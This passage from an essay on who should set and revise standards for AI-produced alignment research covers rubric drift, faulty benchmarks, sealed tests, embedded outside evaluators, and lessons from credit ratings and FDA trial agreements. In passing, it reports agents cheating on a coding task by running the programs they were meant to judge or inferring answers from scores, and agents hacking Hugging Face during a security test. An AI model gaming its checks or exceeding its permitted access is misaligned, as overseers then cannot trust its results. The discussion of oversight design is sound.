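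The experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. Dietitians, for instance, set limits on the added sugar in a breakfast cereal. After reading the answers, all the groups wrote criteria about features that happened to be in them, so their criteria became more alike. The experts also wrote criteria in response to errors in the answers, while the language models did not. This suggests that experts should write a first draft of the standards before seeing any AI-produced papers and revise it after reading some, because seeing the papers first may narrow what they think of.

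Criteria also change once people rely on them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an AI judge at the education company MagicSchool that flagged replies for excessive praise if they contained three or more phrases of praise close together. The company later replaced the count with a description of the problem and limited flags to unambiguous cases. A count is easier to check, but a warm, reasonable reply could contain three such phrases.

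People may score the same work differently at different times even when their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers didn't know that one idea would appear in both rounds. The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity hardly changed. But their scores were so noisy that one person's rating of an idea had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to show with confidence that the person's opinion had changed.

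Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI to match the first set of ratings and had it choose new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 points, and the improvement disappeared once they corrected for this.

The rise of 0.44 points could be chance in a study of this size, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as drift in human standards. The evidence is much better for noise than for drift. The difference matters because adding reviewers would average out noise but not shared drift.

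### Lakatos and the hollow cube

Mathematicians also revise their definitions when they meet unexpected cases. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos described how this happens. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Under this formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

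A cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample in 1813, more than 50 years after Euler published the formula.

One response, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron. He preferred to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if the solid were made of rubber. A hollow cube can't be stretched flat this way, so mathematicians can restrict the theorem to solids that can. They would have had little reason to think of this condition before they had both a proof and a counterexample.

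People could repair research standards in the same way. Some agents in the weak-to-strong experiment cheated on the coding task by running the programs they were supposed to judge. A rule against running programs would be monster-barring. Asking why it counted as cheating leads to a more general rule, that agents may not use any source of answers that humans would lack on a problem beyond human ability. Unlike a ban on running programs, this rule also covers agents that worked out the answers from the server's scores.

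The best argument for developing standards alongside early agents is that the agents supply the counterexamples. But counterexamples may be harder to recognize in alignment research than in geometry. Anyone can count the corners, edges and faces of a hollow cube and see that Euler's formula for polyhedra fails, but a wrong paper that meets a faulty standard may not look like a counterexample to anyone. Geometers also took half a century to find their counterexamples, and although that delay did no harm, a similar one in alignment research could.

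### How carefully built benchmarks turned out to be faulty

Two well-known benchmarks show how flawed a standard can be even when experts prepare it carefully. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs. OpenAI had professional programmers screen the problems before releasing it in 2024.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of a 500-problem AI coding benchmark, covering the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

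FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, had an even higher error rate. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected version that addresses errors in 42% of all the problems.

Strong models made the faults in SWE-bench Verified easier to find. Suppose a weak model fails 400 of the 500 problems, including all 82 faulty ones. A reviewer who reads those 400 will find a fault in about one in five. If a stronger model fails only 138, including the same 82, the reviewer will find a fault in about three in five. The programmers who screened the problems could in principle have caught every fault without AI, but they had no list of failed problems to narrow their search.

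OpenAI's method starts from the problems that models fail, so it finds tests that are too strict but would miss tests that accept wrong solutions. In alignment research, wrongly accepting a claim is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. Anyone auditing an alignment benchmark should therefore examine a random sample of the methods that passed as well as the ones that failed.

These audits weaken the case for fixing a standard permanently before anyone uses it, but not the case for preparing one early. Both organisations had something specific to check and correct because they wrote problems without waiting for stronger models.

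### What a test on weaker agents can show

Testing a standard on old human papers with known outcomes is a good way to check whether it rejects sound research or accepts flawed research, and whether two reviewers who apply it reach the same verdict. This provides little evidence about what AI agents will do when they optimise against the standard.

Weaker agents can reveal some of a standard's flaws. If a weak agent gets a worthless method past the standard, a stronger agent probably could too. For example, Wen and colleagues learned that agents could solve their maths and coding tasks without using the weak teacher, so only their chat data was suitable for the main experiment.

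A weak agent's failure to exploit a standard is much weaker evidence than a success would be, because a stronger agent may find a route that the weak one missed. A standard that required success on small models could also wrongly reject useful methods. Wen and colleagues found that approaches involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

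Planted errors carry over even less well to stronger agents. AI reviewers already seem to find them more easily than natural errors, so a detection rate measured on today's planted errors would poorly predict how many errors a judge will catch in a stronger agent's work.

Developers could measure how well a standard holds up against successive generations of agents. They would fix every exploit that one generation found, freeze the standard, and count the new exploits that the next generation found in the same number of hours. If three generations found 12, 5 and 2 exploits, the repairs would seem to be working. If they found 12, 11 and 13, each repair would have stopped one exploit without making the standard much safer. Even after falling, the count could rise sharply if agents gained a new ability such as gradient hacking.

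Bowkis and colleagues make the related point that an easier training task can stand in for the real one only if success at one indicates success at the other, and this has to remain true when the agent moves from training to real work. The generational test would check whether a standard keeps working as agents change. But people could count only the exploits they recognised, so they would still need another way to tell good research from bad.

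Another difficulty is that improving a standard's wording may not change the verdicts if an AI judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the written criterion and left the answer unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Anyone who amends a standard should run a test like this before trusting an AI judge to apply the new version.

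### Middle courses

Some parts of a standard depend more than others on what agents produce. People can decide now that an agent must report every attempt it made, because that rule makes sense whatever the paper is about. They can't yet write a complete list of the ways an agent might make a bad result look good. It is sensible to fix rules like the first immediately and plan to revise the parts that depend more on what agents produce.

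With versioned standards, each accepted claim would carry the version number of the standard it met. When people found a fault, they would publish a new version and recheck the claims that depended on the faulty part. This answers the objection that people can't foresee every criterion, and it limits how far a flaw can spread. The drawback is the rechecking, which takes little work for an automatic score but a great deal for human review.

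Using an AI judge makes it harder to keep a version of a standard stable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge with a newer model can change its scores even if the standard stays the same, and that the size and direction of the change differ by subject. Reviewers may not be able to keep the old judge, either. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audited their own earlier evaluation, reports that providers had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks, so nobody could rerun the study. A standard that needs an AI judge should therefore use a model whose weights the reviewers can store themselves, even if a better one is available online.

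Zhang and colleagues recommend including a few unchanged items in every round of grading to show whether the graders have become stricter or more lenient. Suppose the average score of new papers rises from 6.0 to 6.5 between two versions of the standards, while the average for a fixed set of old papers rises from 5.0 to 5.4. Only 0.1 points of the new papers' gain is likely to reflect better work. The graders would need a fairly large fixed set because individual ratings are noisy, and they might start to recognise the papers.

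Humans could write several tests now, keep them away from all agents, and open one for each new generation of agents. This best addresses the worry that people will adjust a standard to suit results they already like. It also prevents agents from practising on the test.

The supply of sealed tests is limited, since a test is no longer secret after agents have used it. Ten tests would last about three years if new agents arrived every four months. A sealed test may also have faults that people won't discover until they use it, when it's too late to correct them calmly. Experts who don't work with the agents should therefore attempt each test before anyone seals it.

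People can decide in advance who may change a standard, for what reasons and at what point. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gives a small example. In a rehearsal, the researchers found that their rule for choosing which unclear criteria to rewrite would select nearly all of them. They changed the rule before the real evaluation began and disclosed the change. A rehearsal like this lets people learn from some outputs without seeing the results of the real evaluation.

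Such rules have a drawback when something unexpected happens. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) froze a numbered version of its plan for testing how AI models mark essays, and the plan ruled out substitutes for certain judges. A provider then withdrew one of those judges after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it had marked the English ones. The study kept to the plan, so it has no English results for that judge. A substitute would have filled the gap, but readers couldn't have told whether a difference between the languages came from the essays or from the new judge.

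The proper-noun example suggests that amendments that tighten the standards should be treated differently from those that loosen them. A reviewer who notices a new kind of error could add a criterion immediately, but relaxing a criterion would need approval from someone who doesn't know which papers would benefit. Some criteria would stay too strict for a while, which is acceptable when the alternative is to accept false claims about safety.

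To save time, AI could draft the standards for humans to approve. Eight of the nine participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues were pleasantly surprised by how well the AI's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They usually deleted some criteria and added one or two of their own. One said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

Liking a suggestion is weak evidence that it's good, though. Szymanski and colleagues found that language models' criteria were more generic than the experts' and mostly repeated the question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, warns that AI-written rubrics differ a lot between models and can be worse than having no rubric. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that when an AI expanded human-written criteria, agreement between AI judges and humans fell by 15% to 20%. Short human-written criteria with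 concrete examples worked better.

It would also be easy to approve a bad draft for the wrong reason. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting unclear criteria made AI judges agree more with one another but not with humans. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of AI judges checking other AI judges can amplify a shared preference, such as for fluent writing over accuracy. Before approving a draft, people should therefore use it to grade some papers and compare the verdicts with known answers, which takes much longer than reading the draft and signing off.

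Some people would give AI a larger role than drafting. One argument is that general rules never settle every case, which is why bureaucrats need discretion to apply them. On this view, people could trust an AI to refine alignment principles if it handled unclear cases predictably and accepted correction. But people can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can recognise them, which still requires a standard that the AI didn't write.

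## Who should set the standards?

AI companies currently set most of the standards for alignment research done by their own agents. In the August 2026 study in which agents trained alignment failures out of small models, Anthropic's researchers chose the failures, the benchmarks and the capability gate. Anthropic's models proposed the methods, approved them and audited the winning ones. The only outside participants were 28 researchers who took part as competitors, submitting ideas that Anthropic's staff implemented and scored.

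Outsiders had a larger role in Anthropic's benchmark of research proposals, because its answers are based on scores from ten researchers at two AI safety organisations. But Claude wrote the proposals, and Anthropic's team decided which scores to keep. Baig and colleagues share the benchmark with AI safety researchers who fill out a request form. This may help keep the answers out of models' training data, but it also lets Anthropic decide who can check its work.

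None of this shows that the results are wrong. The August study even reported facts that weakened its case, such as how large a loss of ability its gate could miss. But a company that wants to release a model benefits when its safety methods look effective, and readers can't know which benchmarks it tried and dropped.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders sometimes examine a company's research claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk by automating research. This was close to ordinary peer review. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR found a real weakness there, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

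Other checks have been rushed. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one of them said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Hurried outsiders may therefore have as much trouble judging AI-produced work as the company does.

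METR had much more time for its November report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. That is a reasonable argument for hiding what speeds up AI development, but a much weaker one for hiding most alignment research, because everyone is safer if competitors copy a method that makes models honest.

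The November report also led to a disagreement that nobody has the authority to settle. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. But Anthropic wrote that threshold and decides what it means.

Government institutes mostly test products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another attack to take control of computers the agent could use, which worked about half the time. This testing was useful to OpenAI and its customers, but it is different from judging whether a research paper's conclusion follows from its evidence.

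### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators would watch models in training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

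The terms took some negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then settled on three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't pick its examiners or decide what they may see.

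On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Here are the main arrangements at both companies:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
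| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Can speak freely only with approved employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

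Transluce's job comes closest to checking a research standard, because it will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks, but the two organisations plan a longer one for early 2027. Neither company has asked an evaluator to decide which findings by automated researchers count as established.

One of Apollo's terms could restrict what it publishes about selective reporting. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a team ran 20 tests and reported only the one that worked. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers still wouldn't learn about the other 19 tests.

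Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, one of the critics, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

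Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes one former employee's claim that staff are now afraid to speak. An evaluator who depends on employees to point out missing results will learn less if those employees fear for their jobs.

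### Who pays

Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. On 18 September, Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators not to be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, not to do other significant business with them, and not to receive payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

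METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More donations may soon come from people with shares in AI companies. Resolution, the alignment nonprofit, expects a large inflow of philanthropy after Anthropic's stock market listing. Even if such donors don't interfere, an evaluator can notice that a harsh report could reduce next year's budget.

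Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence that who pays a rater affects its ratings. Investors used to pay the agencies that rate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

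The consequences became serious when the agencies rated complicated mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment was only part of the cause, because the agencies also shared an assumption, used in thousands of ratings, that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide. But an agency that questioned this assumption would have risked losing customers to competitors that accepted it.

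The same could happen to evaluators of alignment research even if they are honest. A company that can choose its evaluator will tend to choose one whose methods it finds reasonable, so strict evaluators will get less work.

### Laws and voluntary promises

The voluntary White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could confirm that the company reviewed every research paper before relying on it, yet never check whether any of the papers were right.

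California legislators have proposed more formal systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. These bills cover AI products and their auditors, so neither would set a standard for research.

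California also sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can punish a company for what its systems did, but only after the company has acted on its mistaken research.

A law could regulate alignment research indirectly, through the case a company makes for releasing a model. The company could cite an alignment result in that case only if the result had met a published standard that the company didn't write. Legislators would have to decide who is qualified to judge the science, but they wouldn't need to judge it themselves.

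### What journals and conferences require

Journals and conferences responded to AI-written text by clarifying who is responsible for it. In 2023 *Nature* ruled that a language model can't be an author, because an author must be accountable for the work. It also required researchers to document their use of language models. In 2025 NeurIPS allowed authors to use language models but held the authors responsible for everything in the paper, and required them to describe the model's role if it was an important part of the method. ICLR went further for its 2026 conference and warned that it could reject papers without review if the authors hadn't disclosed extensive use of a language model.

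These rules make it harder to blame the AI for a mistake, but they don't require any extra evidence. An author could disclose that an agent ran the whole study, accept full responsibility and still leave out 149 failed attempts. It would help to also require alignment papers to include the agent's logs, a count of its attempts and the plan it froze beforehand.

Agents4Science, an experimental conference in 2025, required each paper to have an AI as its lead author. AI reviewers assessed the papers, and human experts judged the leading ones. An event like this is useful for studying how AI research goes wrong, because everyone expects errors. But it is poorly suited to settling claims about safety, since the AI authors and reviewers may share blind spots.

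### How drug companies and regulators agree on a test

A drug company knows more about its drug than anyone else and has the most to gain from a flattering trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this partly through special protocol assessments. Before a large trial begins, the company sends the FDA its plan, including the number of patients, the endpoints (the outcomes that will decide whether the drug works) and the statistical analysis. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If the FDA and the company agree on the plan, the FDA puts that in writing and can't change its mind once the trial has started, unless the company consents or a substantial scientific issue comes to light.

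The agreement does not guarantee that the FDA will approve the drug. The company Amarin had one for ANCHOR, a trial that tested whether Vascepa, a purified fish oil, lowered triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) in people already taking statins. The trial showed that it did. But doctors care about triglycerides mainly as a proxy for heart attacks and strokes, and by then large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented either. The FDA withdrew the agreement in October 2013.

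Amarin was already running a much larger trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In 2018 the company reported that 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had such an event, compared with 22.0% on a placebo, and the FDA approved the wider use the next year. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo harmed patients slightly and made Vascepa look better than it was. The larger trial was still far better evidence than the first, and Amarin could run it only because heart attacks can be counted.

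This system works for several reasons. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so companies have a strong reason to agree on a fair test. It sees confidential data without needing the company's goodwill. It has also reviewed thousands of earlier trials, including many in which a promising proxy proved misleading.

Alignment research lacks all of these, most importantly a final outcome to measure. If regulators came to doubt a test of honesty, they couldn't safely order the equivalent of Amarin's second trial. They would have to ask for a better proxy, and might have no way to show that it was better. A regulator would also need the power to stop a release, which no evaluator in the table above has.

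Part of the procedure would still be useful for a single expensive experiment. A company could propose a plan that names the failure it wants to fix, the number of training runs and the largest acceptable loss of ability. An outside body could agree to the plan and choose a benchmark that the company never sees. Either side could reopen the agreement if it discovered a serious scientific problem, but it would have to publish the reason.

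### Comparing the candidates

No single institution is well placed to do the whole job:

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | High | Full | Low | To investors, and to courts after harm |
| Government institutes | High, but hard to retain | Mostly voluntary | No sales at stake, but political pressure | To elected governments |
| Independent evaluators | High | By agreement with the company | Depends on funding and access | Mainly to donors and their own reputation |
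| Journals and conferences | Varies by reviewer | What authors submit | Good, though many reviewers work for AI companies | To their field |
| Legislatures | Low | Could compel it | Good, apart from lobbying | To voters |

A government body that pays ordinary public-sector salaries will struggle to keep the people who can write a good standard, and the problem is already visible. Much of Resolution's founding team came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran a £30 million research programme. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

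A sensible division would have independent researchers write the tests, a government institute approve them, and journals publish the results with the logs. Companies should be able to comment on drafts, because they know which tests are impractical and which their models have already seen, but they shouldn't have a veto. Legislatures would guarantee access and ensure that the verdict affects release decisions, which the other candidates can't do.

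In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends how outsiders should evaluate frontier models, hoping to inform emerging standards. The advice may well be good, since OpenAI has worked with many evaluators. But if nobody else writes a detailed standard, a company's draft could become the standard by default.

### One standard or several

The best argument for one shared standard is that companies can't pick the standard that suits them. Suppose two standards each wrongly accept 10% of flawed papers, and their mistakes are independent. If a company can use whichever standard its paper passes, 19% of flawed papers will get through, compared with 10% under a single standard. A shared standard also makes results from different companies comparable and gives legislators something to refer to.

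Using several standards can help because any one of them will miss some flaws. If a paper has to pass both standards in the example, only 1% of flawed papers will get through. But more sound papers will fail too. If each standard also rejects 10% of sound papers, only 81% of them will pass both. The benefit disappears if both standards miss the same flaws, which is likely when the people who wrote them trained together or share a theory of what alignment is.

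Having several standards is safer than having one if a claim must meet all of them, but less safe if a company can choose which one to meet. If a developer will rely on a claim to release a powerful model, requiring that claim to meet two standards written by groups with different views seems worth the lost research. For everyday work, one basic standard would be enough, and researchers would be free to argue for others. Experts still disagree so much about which alignment research is good that requiring everyone to use one detailed standard now would mostly enforce its writers' opinions.

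Resolution's decision to stay outside the AI companies rests partly on the same concern. It argues that safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that researchers who join to try something different get drawn into more urgent work. It also chose to stay outside because it may find only evidence that alignment is difficult. In that case, it says, "We might need to yell", which is easier from outside.

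By staying outside AI companies, Resolution gives up easy access to the newest models and a view of how companies train them. It hopes that a large organisation can afford the security that companies may demand before sharing a model. But a company could still refuse access to a group that had just published unfavourable findings about the company's methods, so outside researchers can't be fully independent while their access depends on permission from the company.
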